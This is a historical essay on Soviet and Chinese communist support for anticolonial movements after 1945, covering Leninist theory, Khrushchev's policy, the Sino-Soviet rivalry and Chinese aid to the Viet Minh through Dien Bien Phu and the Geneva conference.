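# Soviet and communist support for anticolonial movements after 1945

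## Soviet and Chinese policy on colonial rule

In 1945 Britain, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and Portugal still ruled most of Africa and large parts of Asia. By the end of 1975 nearly all of those colonies had become independent, some by negotiation and some by war. The organizations that fought for independence, known as anticolonial or liberation movements, rarely had the weapons, money or training to face a European army alone. Much of what they lacked came from the Soviet Union, the People's Republic of China after its founding in 1949, and smaller allies such as Czechoslovakia, East Germany and Cuba. These communist governments acted as patrons, meaning outside powers that supply a weaker party for reasons of their own.

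Soviet reasons for supporting anticolonial movements changed several times between the Russian Revolution of 1917 and the 1960s, and the amount of help changed with them. Soviet leaders could always draw on communist theory to justify backing colonial revolts, but they could also use it to justify dropping them when they needed to.

### Lenin's theory of the colonies

Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels expected industrial workers to overthrow capitalism, which left little role for the colonies, where most people were peasants. Vladimir Lenin, who led the Bolsheviks to power in Russia in October 1917, gave the colonies a much larger role and explained why in his 1916 pamphlet *Imperialism, the Highest Stage of Capitalism*. In a preface of 1920, he estimated that a handful of rich states had earned eight to ten billion francs a year before the First World War from capital they invested abroad.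 He called these earnings superprofits because they came on top of what employers took from workers at home. He argued that employers could use part of them to buy off union leaders and the best-placed workers, who then had good reason to prefer reform to revolution. Because the rich states had already divided the world among themselves, any that wanted more colonies had to take them from a rival, and Lenin believed the First World War was fought for this reason.

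In Lenin's view, the colonies helped to keep capitalism in Europe solvent and its workers quiet, so a colonial revolt could damage it from outside. Telepneva (2021) writes in *Cold War Liberation*, a history of Soviet policy in Portugal's African colonies, that Lenin saw national liberation as imperialism's weakest link. In July 1920, the Indian communist M. N. Roy addressed the second congress of the Communist International (Comintern), through which Moscow directed foreign communist parties from 1919 to 1943. He argued that capitalism in England would have collapsed long ago without its colonies, and that European workers would not overthrow capitalism until it lost that source of profit.

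Supporting anticolonial movements often meant allying with people who did not want socialism. Colonies had few industrial workers and even fewer communists, and their nationalist movements were often led by merchants, lawyers or landowners. Lenin (1920), in *Draft Theses on National and Colonial Questions*, told communist parties to assist these "bourgeois-democratic" movements. The parties should enter a temporary alliance, keep their own organization separate, however small, and prepare for a later struggle against their allies.

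Some delegates at the congress objected that wealthy nationalists often struck deals with the colonial power against their own poor. The drafting commission therefore replaced "bourgeois-democratic" with "national-revolutionary" almost everywhere. Lenin explained that the change meant communists would support a nationalist movement only if it was really revolutionary and left them free to organize the peasants. Four years later his successor, Stalin, set an easier test in *The Foundations of Leninism*, under which a leader's beliefs mattered much less than whom he was fighting. The Emir of Afghanistan was a monarchist, but Stalin held that his struggle was "objectively" revolutionary because his fight for independence weakened imperialism.

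Marxists had generally assumed that a society must pass through capitalism before it could reach socialism. In 1920 Lenin also told the congress that poor countries could avoid the capitalist stage if the Soviet government came to their aid "with every means at its disposal", a claim that became important much later. He admitted he could not say in advance what those means would be.

Lenin and Stalin both left themselves room to withhold support from anticolonial movements. Lenin wrote that the workers' struggle in any one country must give way to the interests of the struggle worldwide. Stalin applied this rule to colonies, arguing that communists should support national movements that weakened imperialism, but that support was "out of the question" where a movement conflicted with the wider cause. While the Soviet Union was the only large communist state, its leaders could easily treat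 its safety and the interests of world revolution as the same thing.

### Comintern campaigns and the retreat of the 1930s

In the 1920s the Comintern took up the anticolonial cause in earnest. It tried to bring black workers into trade unions, started the first Soviet programme of African studies and ran mass campaigns against racism, including the mistreatment of African Americans in the United States. African and African American activists travelled to Moscow to see the socialist experiment.

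By 1934 the Comintern was pulling back from its support for anticolonial movements. Nazi Germany had become the main danger to the Soviet Union, and the most useful allies against it, Britain and France, had the two largest colonial empires. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, the Soviet Union gave the Ethiopians only lukewarm support. In 1939 Stalin signed a non-aggression pact with Germany. Telepneva writes that these policy changes deeply disappointed many anticolonial activists. Stalin's purges also destroyed much of the Comintern's staff, and he dissolved the organization in 1943.

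The Soviet state also lost most of its knowledge of Africa in the purges. Ivan Potekhin, one of its few Africa specialists, had been working with colleagues at a Comintern institute on how African societies might bypass capitalism. In 1936 the institute expelled him for "Trotskyism", a light punishment by the standards of 1937. Rostislav Ulianovskii, who ran the Far East and colonies section of another Comintern institute, was sent to the labour camps in 1935 and was rehabilitated only twenty years later.

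The Soviet Union came out of the Second World War with far more prestige than before, but Stalin put relations with the West first and took little interest in Africa. Even in Asia, it was largely China that armed the Viet Minh, the movement fighting French rule in Vietnam. Anyone thinking of relying on Moscow in 1950 had reason to hesitate, because Soviet leaders had already cut their support for colonial peoples once, though those peoples had done nothing to cause it.

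### Khrushchev's turn

After Stalin died in 1953, Nikita Khrushchev emerged as the leading figure among his successors. Khrushchev argued that nuclear weapons had made direct war with the West unthinkable, so the two systems would have to compete in other ways, most obviously in the poor countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. In late 1955 he made a well-publicized tour of India, Burma and Afghanistan. In India he challenged Western leaders to "compete without war".

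On 27 September 1955 Egypt's leader, Gamal Abdel Nasser, announced that he was buying weapons from Czechoslovakia. Telepneva values the weapons at $45.7 million and says that Prague initiated the sale. Foreign governments nonetheless saw it as a sign of a bold new Soviet policy in a region that European powers had long treated as their own. In January 1956 the Soviet foreign ministry cited the sale and the Asian tour as proof that socialist countries could expand their ties in the region together, and Khrushchev began urging his Eastern European allies to build economic and diplomatic relations of their own.

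In February 1956, at the Twentieth Congress of the Soviet Communist Party, Nikita Khrushchev made "peaceful coexistence" official doctrine, meaning that the socialist and capitalist blocs should compete without a world war. He told the delegates that a new world war was not inevitable and that countries could take different, peaceful roads to socialism. In a closed session he then spoke for four hours about Stalin's crimes and promised a return to "Leninist principles".

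Soviet academics revived Lenin's claim that countries could skip capitalism and developed it as the "non-capitalist path". A former colony would build state farms, roads and publicly owned industry with Soviet loans and advisers, and so move towards socialism without first developing a capitalist class. The theory also let Soviet officials justify dealing with noncommunist leaders, such as Nasser and Kwame Nkrumah of newly independent Ghana, by describing them as on the way to socialism. Khrushchev was prepared to court such men even where it meant sacrificing the local communist party.

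On 23 September 1960 Khrushchev asked the United Nations General Assembly to declare an immediate end to colonial rule everywhere. In December the Assembly instead adopted a declaration drafted by Asian and African states. The vote was 89 to none, with nine abstentions, including the United States, Britain, France and Portugal.

Peaceful coexistence made it unclear whether Moscow would support movements already at war, since a local conflict could grow into a nuclear one. Khrushchev addressed this in a speech to party officials on 6 January 1961. He divided wars into world wars, local wars between states, and wars of national liberation. He opposed the first two kinds, but he considered liberation wars, such as the Algerian revolt against France, inevitable as long as imperialism existed, and he promised to help those who fought them.

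The American press emphasized Khrushchev's promise to support wars of liberation. The Michigan Daily (1961) reported that the communist movement "fully supports" such wars, and Time printed the words "without reservation". But the Central Intelligence Agency's *Current Intelligence Weekly Review* observed that Khrushchev had avoided saying whether the bloc would help liberation forces if doing so risked a military clash with the West. He had called peaceful coexistence the "general line" of Soviet foreign policy and had said that the main thing now was to win time in the economic contest with capitalism.

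The analysts' reading seems sounder. A movement could reasonably expect Soviet weapons while it was fighting only the European state that ruled its territory, but it had no promise of Soviet help if the United States joined the fighting.

### Why Khrushchev did it

Historians have argued since the 1950s about what drove Soviet policy, and Telepneva shows how far their answers have followed the politics of the day. Western observers in the 1950s and 1960s tended to blame an expansionist ideology. During the détente of the 1970s, many preferred to explain Soviet conduct by national interest and security. After 1991, with some of the archives open, ideology came back into favour as an explanation, though in a looser sense. Telepneva treats it as the way officials understood events rather than a set of rules they followed. The historian Vladislav Zubok combines the two explanations in what he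 calls a "revolutionary-imperial paradigm".

There is decent evidence that Khrushchev believed in the anticolonial cause. He had risen through the party in the years of the Comintern's antiracist campaigns, and his peasant childhood had left him with strong feelings about injustice. His son Sergei recalled that for his father "the almost forgotten dream of revolution was reborn" in the colonies. A son's recollection is weak evidence alone, but it fits the pattern of Soviet spending. Sub-Saharan Africa in 1955 offered the Soviet Union few obvious economic or military gains, so a purely defensive state could have left it alone.

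Self-interest better explains other parts of Soviet policy. Khrushchev came to power with no experience of foreign affairs and faced more experienced rivals, and bold initiatives abroad raised his standing. Moscow also gained allies in Asia and Africa at little expense. In the Congo crisis of 1960, Moscow could not send military help quickly over that distance and would not risk a world war to do so. Afterwards Soviet leaders relied more on their intelligence services, an approach Telepneva calls fighting the Cold War "on the cheap".

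She adds a domestic motive that older accounts tended to miss. Khrushchev had told Soviet citizens that socialism was sound and that Stalin had spoiled it, and he needed the newly independent countries to show that it could work. Georgii Mirskii, who studied the non-capitalist path at a Moscow institute in the 1950s, remembered that he and his colleagues felt like innovators fighting Stalin's dogmatism.

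These motives were usually compatible, which is why the dispute is so hard to settle. Most plausibly, belief and domestic politics explain why Soviet leaders took an interest in places that had little bearing on their own security, while state interest limited what they would risk there. The domestic motive also helps explain why the policy outlived Khrushchev, whom his colleagues removed in 1964. The party had tied socialism's reputation to support for liberation and could not easily abandon that support. By then, hundreds of officials, scholars and intelligence officers also had careers that depended on the policy.

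### The Chinese alternative

China's leaders objected to almost everything about the Twentieth Congress, including the attack on Stalin, the idea of a peaceful transition to socialism and, above all, peaceful coexistence with the West. The quarrel, which historians call the Sino-Soviet split, grew from 1956 and was public by the early 1960s.

China's case on colonial questions was simple and easy to promote. It held that independence an empire granted willingly was not worth much. In 1960 the Chinese foreign ministry, commenting on the fighting in the Congo and Cameroon, urged Africans to struggle for the independence that imperialism opposed, including economic independence, and not to settle for the kind it was ready to concede. By 1963 Beijing was publicly accusing Moscow of betrayal. *Apologists of Neo-Colonialism* (1963), one of its printed attacks, described the "modern revisionists",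 meaning the Soviet leadership, as in fact siding with the colonialists.

The American historian Jeremy Friedman's *Shadow Cold War* (2015), which uses archives from ten countries, centers on this quarrel between Soviet and Chinese leaders. *Two Revolutions, One International Legal Order* (Loefflad, 2019) summarizes Friedman's thesis that Soviet leaders put anti-capitalism first, while Chinese leaders gave priority to anti-imperialism. In his account, the Soviets saw inequality within nations as the basic problem and wanted to solve it by building state industry and a working class that would in time take power. The Chinese thought the basic problem was inequality between nations, so they wanted to unite the colonized world, expel Western influence and confront the West directly.

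A government that took Soviet advice would plan for heavy industry over decades and could trade with the West in the meantime. The Chinese recommended light industry, farming and self-reliance. The Soviet programme had less to offer movements that did not yet have a country to develop, and Friedman finds that peaceful coexistence put them off. The Chinese could also present the Soviets as one more white power interfering in Asia and Africa. Such appeals worked well enough to worry Moscow, even though China had far less aid to give. Friedman argues that the Soviet Union committed itself to armed anticolonial struggle in the mid-1960s largely because of Chinese pressure, and then found the commitment hard to reverse, even after China recalled most of its diplomats during the Cultural Revolution. Competition between the two powers within particular movements is clearest in Mozambique and Rhodesia.

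Reviewers of *Shadow Cold War* (2016) admired its research but were less sure about its explanation. A reviewer in *The China Quarterly* questioned whether ideology started the Sino-Soviet competition. In the 1950s Soviet money and thousands of Soviet experts were rebuilding the Chinese economy, and it is hard to believe Chinese leaders would have endangered that over doctrine. Old grievances against Stalin might also explain the rivalry, as might particular events such as Soviet support for India in its 1959 border conflict with China. In the reviewer's judgement, nobody can tell which came first without fuller documents.

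Loefflad instead objects that Marxists had long treated capitalism and imperialism as parts of a single system, yet Friedman accepts the disputants' division between them without asking what produced it. To explain the division, Loefflad points to the legal positions of the Soviet Union and China. The Soviet Union had a permanent seat and a veto in the United Nations Security Council, so it had a stake in existing institutions. The government in Taiwan held China's seat until 1971. Friedman himself reports that Beijing disliked Indian and Egyptian efforts to end colonial rule through the United Nations partly because they lent authority to a body that excluded it.

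A CIA analysis from January 1961 further complicates Friedman's thesis. It reported that Khrushchev, supposedly the champion of class struggle, courted nationalists such as Nehru in India, Nasser in Egypt and Sukarno in Indonesia, while the Chinese wanted less aid to these men and more effort to bring them down. Friedman can answer this, since he describes Beijing as examining the class origins of foreign leaders to predict which of them would stand firm against the West. That answer preserves his thesis but makes it less neat. His labels describe how each side argued better than they explain why the two fell out. The cause of the dispute mattered less to the movements than its effect, which was that from about 1960 two communist powers competed for their loyalty and each risked losing it to the other.

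### How a request became a shipment

The Soviet leadership was preoccupied with the United States, Europe and China and seldom thought about Africa, so a few mid-ranking officials did most of the work on Africa. Telepneva's account of these officials lets readers follow a typical African request through the system.

1. The movement's leaders approached the Soviet Afro-Asian Solidarity Committee, which Moscow had set up in 1956. On paper it was a public organization and the Soviet branch of a wider body with its secretariat in Cairo. In practice it was the first point of contact for visitors who did not represent a state, and it acted as their official host in Moscow.

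2. The committee answered to the International Department of the party's Central Committee, the section that handled foreign parties and liberation movements. A desk officer there met the visitors, compared their claims with reports from embassies, journalists and the intelligence services, and helped to prepare a recommendation.

3. The recommendation went up to the Central Committee leadership for approval. Cash came from a fund with the innocuous title of International Trade Union Fund for Assistance to Left Workers' Organizations, which the International Department allocated.

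4. If the movement wanted arms, officers of the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, reviewed its list of weapons, advised on strategy and took part in the training. The KGB, the state security service, kept up secret contacts and reported on rivals within the movement.

5. The weapons then had to reach the fighters. A movement in exile depended on a host state, an independent neighbour that let it keep camps, offices and supply routes on its soil. If that government closed its port or its border, approval in Moscow was of little use.

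Soviet policy toward African liberation movements depended a great deal on individual desk officers. The International Department set up an Africa section only in 1961. Its first head, Petr Manchkha, had previously dealt with Albania and Greece and had no training in African affairs. Petr Evsiukov, who covered the Portuguese colonies, got the job because he spoke Portuguese, a rare skill in the Soviet Union. He had been wounded twice in the Second World War, and Telepneva thinks his military past helped him get on with guerrilla leaders. Officials like these often lobbied for the movements they dealt with. The foreign ministry had its own priorities and often clashed with the department, but the department had the final say on African liberation movements.

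The system gave a well-connected leader real influence, and Telepneva's main argument is that African leaders used it skilfully. They needed to, because several groups in the Portuguese colonies claimed to speak for the same nation, and the one that secured outside arms was likely to crowd out the rest. But the aid also brought pressure. Soviet and Czechoslovak intelligence officers recruited collaborators among the people they were helping, and Soviet military advisers, who thought little of hit-and-run raids, pressed for larger operations and heavier weapons.

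### The charge that the Soviet Union was itself an empire

Western governments could answer Soviet criticism of colonial rule by pointing to the Soviet Union's own control over other peoples. It had inherited the tsars' conquests in Central Asia and the Caucasus, and after 1945 it imposed communist governments on much of Eastern Europe. In November 1956, within days of the Anglo-French attack on Egypt over the Suez Canal, Soviet tanks crushed an uprising in Hungary. The country's prime minister, Imre Nagy, was later executed.

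Stalin had already given an answer in 1924, when he wrote that the Bolsheviks had broken up the Russian empire and that its peoples had then freely joined the new state, with a right to leave. He called the Soviet Union the "living prototype" of a future union of all peoples. In the January 1961 speech, Khrushchev pointed to Central Asia as proof that backward regions could catch up with industrial ones with help from more advanced nations, above all the Russians. Soviet officials showcased the region to visitors from Asia and Africa. The Angolan nationalist Mário Pinto de Andrade, for instance, visited Tashkent, the capital of Soviet Uzbekistan, in 1958.

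The answer has serious weaknesses. No republic could use its right to leave until the Soviet Union was falling apart. Lenin had told the Comintern congress in 1920 that Turkestan was a former tsarist colony with almost no working class, and that Russian communists had taken the leading role there because they had to. That same summer another Bolshevik, Yevgeni Preobrazhensky, suggested in comments on Lenin's draft that force would inevitably be used against national leaders who refused an economic agreement with a future socialist Europe. Lenin rejected the remark as "radically wrong", but it shows that the idea was circulating in the party. The claim that a more advanced nation was lifting up a backward one was also uncomfortably close to what British and French officials said about their own colonies.

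Anticolonial leaders responded differently. Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, argued at the Bandung conference of Asian and African governments in April 1955 that Soviet conduct in Eastern Europe might be objectionable but was not colonialism. But Loefflad, following Friedman, describes widespread resentment of Soviet paternalism and a fear that Moscow would come to terms with the colonial powers at the movements' expense, as it had in the 1930s. Movements already fighting had less choice. Portugal belonged to NATO, the Western military alliance, and Telepneva notes that military support for the movements fighting it came mainly from socialist countries, so a movement that refused Soviet or Chinese weapons on principle would probably have had very few.

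## Vietnam, 1945 to 1954

Ho Chi Minh, the veteran communist who led the Viet Minh, declared Vietnam independent on 2 September 1945. For more than four years no foreign government recognized his state, the Democratic Republic of Vietnam, and from December 1946 it was at war with France. In January 1950 China and the Soviet Union recognized it, and by the summer Chinese weapons were crossing the border. Comparing the war before and after 1950 therefore suggests how much a patron could help a movement, though imperfectly, because American aid to France also grew after 1949 and the Viet Minh was becoming more capable anyway.

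### Fighting without a patron

Before 1950 the Viet Minh's largest regular source of weapons was equipment captured from the French army, according to *The Role of the Sanctuary in Insurgency* (Zasloff 1967), a study for the US Air Force. American and British planes had also dropped some weapons during the Second World War for use against Japan, and the Japanese handed over 30,000 rifles and 1,000 automatic weapons that they had taken from the French in 1945. Local workshops made a few crude items.

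The Viet Minh also bought weapons from the 180,000 Chinese Nationalist troops who occupied northern Vietnam after Japan's surrender. The troops looted the country and backed Ho's rivals. In 1946 Ho accepted a French return, partly to get rid of them. He told the French historian Paul Mus that he preferred putting up with the French a little longer to putting up with the Chinese for the rest of his life. China had ruled Vietnam for centuries, and the memory of that rule persisted even after Ho came to depend on Chinese communists.

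The Viet Minh survived these years without a patron, and France never came close to destroying it, but it could not drive the French out either. It fought in units no larger than a battalion. In 1948 Regiment 9, one of its best, had 1,800 men, two mortars and two 75 mm guns. By 1951 the regiment had 3,500 men, 24 mortars and nine recoilless guns. Across the country, the number of regular battalions rose from 32 in April 1949 to 117 in June 1951. Chinese weapons account for only part of this growth. Zasloff argues that the Viet Minh could use the aid well because it had already built up its leadership and manpower.

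### Why Stalin left Vietnam to China

Ho wrote to Mao Zedong in August 1949 to ask for help of every kind. In January 1950 he went to China himself, and told his hosts he had walked barefoot for seventeen days to reach the border. Chen's *China and the French Indochina War* traces his talks there through Chinese party documents. On 18 January China became the first country to recognize Ho's government, and the Soviet Union followed on 30 January. In February Ho travelled on to Moscow, where Stalin received him coolly.

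Stalin was mainly concerned with Europe. He knew little about Ho, was suspicious of his intentions and doubted that Ho's government could do much. He therefore referred the request for weapons to the Chinese. The previous summer he had agreed on a "division of labor" with Liu Shaoqi, Mao's deputy, under which China would take the larger role in promoting revolution in East Asia. The arrangement let Stalin support a colonial revolt without confronting a Western power himself, which suited his old rule that such revolts must not endanger the wider cause.

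China's leaders were keener than Soviet leaders to help Ho Chi Minh, partly because they thought they had a duty to spread a revolution modelled on their own. They also feared an attack on China through Korea, Taiwan or Indochina, and some Nationalist units had fled to the Vietnamese border. Helping Ho seemed even more urgent after the Korean War broke out in June 1950. Luo Guibo, China's chief political adviser in Vietnam, recalls Mao saying that the aid was mutual, because a Vietnamese victory would free China's southern border from a French threat.

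According to Luo's *A Glorious Model of Proletarian Internationalism* (1992), Mao also wanted the aid to be free and without political conditions. The CIA's *Acquisition of War Materiel by the Democratic Republic of Vietnam* describes a late-1950 arrangement in which Vietnam would pay for munitions and advisers with cereals. The agency labelled this information unevaluated, and China was shipping grain to Vietnam that year, so it is weak evidence against Luo's account.

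### What China sent

Between April and September 1950, by Chen's count, China delivered more than 14,000 rifles and pistols, 1,700 machine guns, about 150 mortars and artillery pieces, and 2,800 tons of grain. It also sent ammunition, medicine, uniforms and communications equipment. Most of the weapons China supplied during the war were American, captured from the Nationalists or in Korea. The trucks were Soviet, and some of the anti-tank weapons were Czechoslovak.

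Vietnamese sources put total Chinese aid from May 1950 to June 1954 at 21,517 tons. *Aid, Chinese Communist*, an entry in the Université du Québec à Montréal's dictionary of the war, gives this figure with a yearly breakdown. The French army made its own estimates, which Zasloff takes from the American analyst George Tanham. The monthly averages below are calculated from the Vietnamese figures.

| Period | Vietnamese figure, tons (UQAM) | Average per month | French estimate per month (Zasloff) |
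|---|---|---|---|
| May to December 1950 | 3,983 | 498 | none given |
| 1951 | 6,086 | 507 | 10 to 20 |
| 1952 | 2,160 | 180 | 250 by the end of the year |
| 1953 | 4,400 | 367 | 400 to 600 |
| January to June 1954 | 4,892 | 815 | 1,500 in March, 4,000 in June |

The yearly figures add up to four tons more than the stated total, a negligible difference. The disagreement with the French estimates is more important. The French estimate for 1951 is at most 240 tons, which is probably far too low, because the CIA's *Vietnamese Engineer Training, China; Chinese Communist Military Supplies for Vietnamese Communists* cites about 1,000 tons of rifles and ammunition sent between 20 September and 1 October of that year alone. For the summer of 1950, the CIA's *Chinese Communist Military Aid to Viet Minh Troops* (1950) gives 570 tons in about six weeks, which is close to the Vietnamese average.

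The French estimate for 1954 is much higher than the Vietnamese one. Even four months at 1,500 tons would come to 6,000 tons, more than the Vietnamese figure for the entire half-year. Deliveries after the ceasefire may explain part of the gap. From July to September, under an arrangement called Plan Z, the Viet Minh received a further 11,546 tons and 1,116 vehicles that China and the Soviet Union had budgeted but not yet delivered. The tonnage averaged about 3,850 a month, very close to the French peak. French intelligence may have counted goods on their way to Vietnam that the Vietnamese recorded only on arrival. This is a guess, and it does not fit well with the French dating of the peak to June.

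The Vietnamese total may also be incomplete. *A border region ‘exuded with militant friendship’* (2011) uses Chinese provincial records to argue that the border provinces sent far more aid than earlier studies had found. Guangxi alone sent 1,533 tons of grain in July 1950.

A French intelligence officer told Zasloff that China never provided more than a fifth of the Viet Minh's supplies by weight. But about three-quarters of this aid was fuel and ammunition, and the rest was mostly weapons, medical supplies and signals equipment. The Viet Minh could find its own rice and capture rifles, but it could not make artillery shells in quantity.

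By the end of the war, China had also trained some 40,000 Vietnamese soldiers on its own territory, with separate schools for officers, engineers and tank crews. It sent few of its own people to Vietnam. The military advisory group that arrived in August 1950 had 79 experienced commanders, and the group's leaders assigned them to Vietnamese headquarters down to battalion level. When the Viet Minh asked for Chinese "volunteers" in 1952, Beijing refused.

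### The border campaign and the delta

The first task was to open the border. General Chen Geng, whom Ho had asked for by name, arrived in July 1950 with a plan to surround the French-held town of Cao Bang, take the small posts around it and destroy any relief force on the road. The campaign began on 16 September. By mid-October the French had abandoned their line of frontier forts, after losing nearly 3,000 men by the Chinese count and 6,000 by Zasloff's. The Viet Minh had fought with whole divisions for the first time, and it now had all of southern China as a safe rear area.

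Ho wrote to Mao that Chinese and Soviet help had been "the principal cause of this victory". He had reason to overstate its importance, since he was thanking a supplier and hoping for more. The strongest evidence that the help mattered is the dramatic change within a few months of the first deliveries.

Between December 1950 and June 1951, the Viet Minh's commander, Vo Nguyen Giap, attacked the French three times in the Red River Delta, the rice-growing plain around Hanoi. His Chinese advisers had discussed the plan with him and Beijing had endorsed it, but French artillery inflicted heavy casualties and Giap had to give up. The Chinese adviser Luo Guibo then proposed moving the war to the mountains of the northwest, where the French would have to fight far from their bases.

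Giap's campaign went well until he reached Na San in late 1952. The French had fortified the village, supplied it through an airstrip and put 12,000 troops in the area. He attacked on 30 November and called off the assault within days. In *The Battle of Điện Biên Phủ*, Goscha writes that the Vietnamese and Chinese learned from this defeat that to take such a camp they would need enough artillery to wreck the airstrip, enough anti-aircraft guns to keep out supply planes, and trucks, porters and food for a long siege. After the Korean armistice of July 1953, China had more trucks and guns to spare.

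### Dien Bien Phu

On 20 November 1953 French paratroopers seized Dien Bien Phu, a valley near the Laotian border, and began to build another fortified camp. General Henri Navarre, the French commander, wanted the Viet Minh to attack it. He did not believe that Giap could bring heavy guns through the mountains or supply a long battle there.

Giap assembled 51,000 regular troops around the French garrison of 12,000 at Dien Bien Phu. His men took their guns apart, carried them into the hills and reassembled them in hidden positions. They placed howitzers on the slopes facing the camp and fired straight down at it, a method the Chinese had used in Korea. French artillery experts had expected the high ridges to protect the camp, since shells fired from behind them would overshoot it. The attack began on 13 March 1954. Within four days the airstrip was largely unusable, and anti-aircraft fire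 soon forced the French to drop supplies from as high as 2,000 metres.

During the siege China sent more than 200 trucks, 10,000 barrels of oil, over 100 artillery pieces, 60,000 shells and about 2.4 million bullets. It also sent back four Vietnamese anti-aircraft battalions that had been training in China, and brought engineers from Korea to advise on trenches and tunnels. Before the last assault Beijing told its advisers, "Do not save artillery shells." Soviet-designed Katyusha rocket launchers, which also came through China, helped break the remaining defences, and the garrison surrendered on 7 May.

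Accounts differ on how many of the heaviest guns were Chinese. The French journalist Jules Roy counted twenty-four 105 mm howitzers, while a French intelligence officer counted twelve, eight supplied by China and four captured from the French. Zasloff considers the Chinese ammunition essential on either count.

Comparing Na San with Dien Bien Phu shows the effect of aid better than the change in 1950 does. Much the same army attacked the same kind of camp sixteen months apart, and the second time it had the artillery to close the airstrip. Giap had also prepared for months and could supply his troops more easily at Dien Bien Phu, but no amount of preparation would have replaced the shells.

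Nearly everything else came from the Vietnamese. According to Goscha, 261,453 people carried supplies, at least half of them women, using 21,000 bicycles. The army's supply service obtained 25,000 tons of rice by purchase, persuasion and force, in a region where earlier campaigns had already caused famine. China's Yunnan province sent 1,870 tons. The official count of Vietnamese military casualties is 13,930, but Goscha thinks the true losses for the whole campaign, including porters, were about 25,000.

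### Who directed the battle

For years neither the Chinese nor the Vietnamese government admitted to the aid, and Ho repeatedly denied it. Both feared that open support would bring in the United States, and the Viet Minh did not want its own people to see it as China's client. Once the aid was no longer secret, the two governments argued over who deserved the credit.

Nguyen's *Chinese military advisors in Vietnam in the early 1950s* compares Chinese and Vietnamese accounts of the advisers' role. In the Chinese version, the advisers dominated decisions and corrected Giap's mistakes at Dien Bien Phu, while in the Vietnamese version they offered suggestions that commanders were free to ignore. Giap's memoirs devote about ten of their 1,360 pages to the advisers. He claims that they recommended mass frontal assaults, which he refused, and that he cancelled the first attack, planned for 25 January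 1954, without consulting them. Some of his artillery was late and the French defences were stronger than expected, so cancelling the attack probably saved his best divisions.

The documents fit neither version completely. In August 1953 the Vietnamese leadership, on Giap's initiative, voted to shift the main effort back to the delta. Beijing sent two urgent telegrams opposing the change, and in September Ho and his colleagues returned to the northwestern plan, which led to Dien Bien Phu. In April 1954 Beijing sent detailed tactics for the siege, down to the use of snipers, but told its chief military adviser to propose them to the Vietnamese. Luo remembers Mao insisting that Chinese views were "for your reference only", though Luo's memoir is a tribute to Mao, so he had reason to stress this. But General Chen Geng complained in his diary that Giap was "slippery" and took criticism badly,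 which suggests that Giap did not simply follow orders.

Most likely, China greatly influenced where the Viet Minh fought, while Vietnamese commanders decided when to attack. The American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told Congress in April 1954 that Chinese soldiers were manning radar-controlled guns and driving 1,000 trucks at Dien Bien Phu. A senior French intelligence officer later called this "highly exaggerated" and suspected that someone had produced the evidence to suit a request from Washington.

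Chinese influence was political as well as military. The Viet Minh copied Chinese methods of party discipline, including campaigns of criticism and public denunciation. It lost many of the noncommunist doctors, teachers and writers who had joined to fight France. Zasloff thinks Vietnamese leaders adopted these methods because they found them useful, not because China forced them to. Even so, the alliance made it easier for them to impose harsher rule.

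### France's American patron

France also had outside help. The United States recognized the rival Vietnamese government under the former emperor Bao Dai in February 1950, shortly after Beijing and Moscow had recognized Ho's. It then massively increased its aid to the French war, partly in response to China's involvement. By 1954, Zasloff writes, the United States was paying the entire cost of France's war.

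He puts Chinese aid at perhaps one-ninth of the American contribution. He cites a French general's estimate that in 1953 the Americans delivered 10,000 tons a month, and the Chinese and Soviets 2,000. The ratio is uncertain, but by either estimate France received far more aid than its opponents and still lost. American money and equipment did not solve France's shortage of soldiers. The French government refused to send Navarre reinforcements, and he kept troops in an offensive in central Vietnam that he would not cancel even to save Dien Bien Phu. French voters, who had never cared much about the war, increasingly wanted France to withdraw.

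Chinese help also had a drawback for the Viet Minh, because it gave Washington a reason to strengthen the French. Zasloff considers it impossible to judge whether the Viet Minh could have won without China. It could probably have kept fighting, as it had before 1950, and France might eventually have tired of the war. But a victory like the one at Dien Bien Phu in 1954 is much harder to imagine without Chinese guns.

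### The Geneva conference

The conference on Indochina opened in Geneva on 8 May 1954, the day after the French surrender. The Viet Minh's patrons had wanted a settlement for months. Stalin's successors hoped to ease tensions abroad so they could focus on the Soviet economy. In September 1953 they had proposed a meeting of the five major powers, including China.

China's leaders also wanted to concentrate on their economy after the Korean War. Geneva was their first chance to appear as a major power at an international conference. Their plan, approved on 2 March, was to weaken the American embargo against China and divide France from the United States. They wanted to keep American bases out of Indochina, and a communist state in northern Vietnam would give them a buffer. None of these aims required the Viet Minh to control the whole country.

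In late March, before the final assaults at Dien Bien Phu, China's premier, Zhou Enlai, had suggested to Ho that he accept a dividing line across Vietnam. The Vietnamese agreed to a temporary division, but after their victory Pham Van Dong, who led their delegation, demanded control of most of Vietnam and a place in the settlement for allied forces in Laos and Cambodia. He presented the Vietnamese troops in those countries as volunteers.

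On 15 June Zhou and the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, told Dong that this position would wreck the talks. They wanted him to withdraw the troops in exchange for a better dividing line in Vietnam, and he gave way under heavy pressure. Zhou then met Ho and Giap at Liuzhou in southern China from 3 to 5 July. Giap reported that the enemy still had about 470,000 troops against his 300,000 and held the large cities. He thought winning all of Indochina would take at least two more years, and more likely three to five. Zhou warned that the United States would intervene if the Viet Minh asked for too much.

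Ho agreed to a line at the 16th or 17th parallel. Dong still seemed reluctant, so on the night of 12 July Zhou pressed him again, promising that once the French had gone "all of Vietnam will be yours". The French prime minister, Pierre Mendès France, had promised to resign if he had no agreement by 20 July, and he insisted on the 17th parallel, about 110 kilometres north of the 16th. Zhou accepted this with Molotov's approval.

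Zasloff concludes that China was too willing to pursue its own goals at the expense of a dependent ally. Later historians have questioned how much the pressure mattered. Goscha points out that Ho's party admitted in its debates that it could not yet defeat the French throughout Indochina. Its leaders feared American intervention as much as Zhou did, and their people were exhausted and short of food. Some historians add that the party's leaders had already decided to settle quickly because Ngo Dinh Diem, an anticommunist with American connections, had been appointed premier in Saigon in June.

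These reasons explain why Ho wanted peace in July better than they explain why Dong had to give up his demands over Laos and Cambodia, or why the line moved north in the last week. Pressure from his patrons was probably decisive on those points. The Viet Minh had little to bargain with. *NIE 10 3 54*, an American intelligence estimate of 1954, judged that their ability to supply their forces would depend "almost completely" on China. The Vietnamese did at least have a delegation at the talks, unlike the people of West New Guinea when other governments settled their future in 1962.

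China got nearly everything it wanted at Geneva. The Viet Minh got the north and a declaration that elections in 1956 would reunite the country, but neither the United States nor the Saigon government signed it. Diem refused to hold the elections, and by the end of the decade Vietnam was at war again. In 1979 China went to war with the united communist Vietnam it had helped to create. Chen traces the enmity between them to their alliance against the French.

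## Algeria, 1954 to 1962

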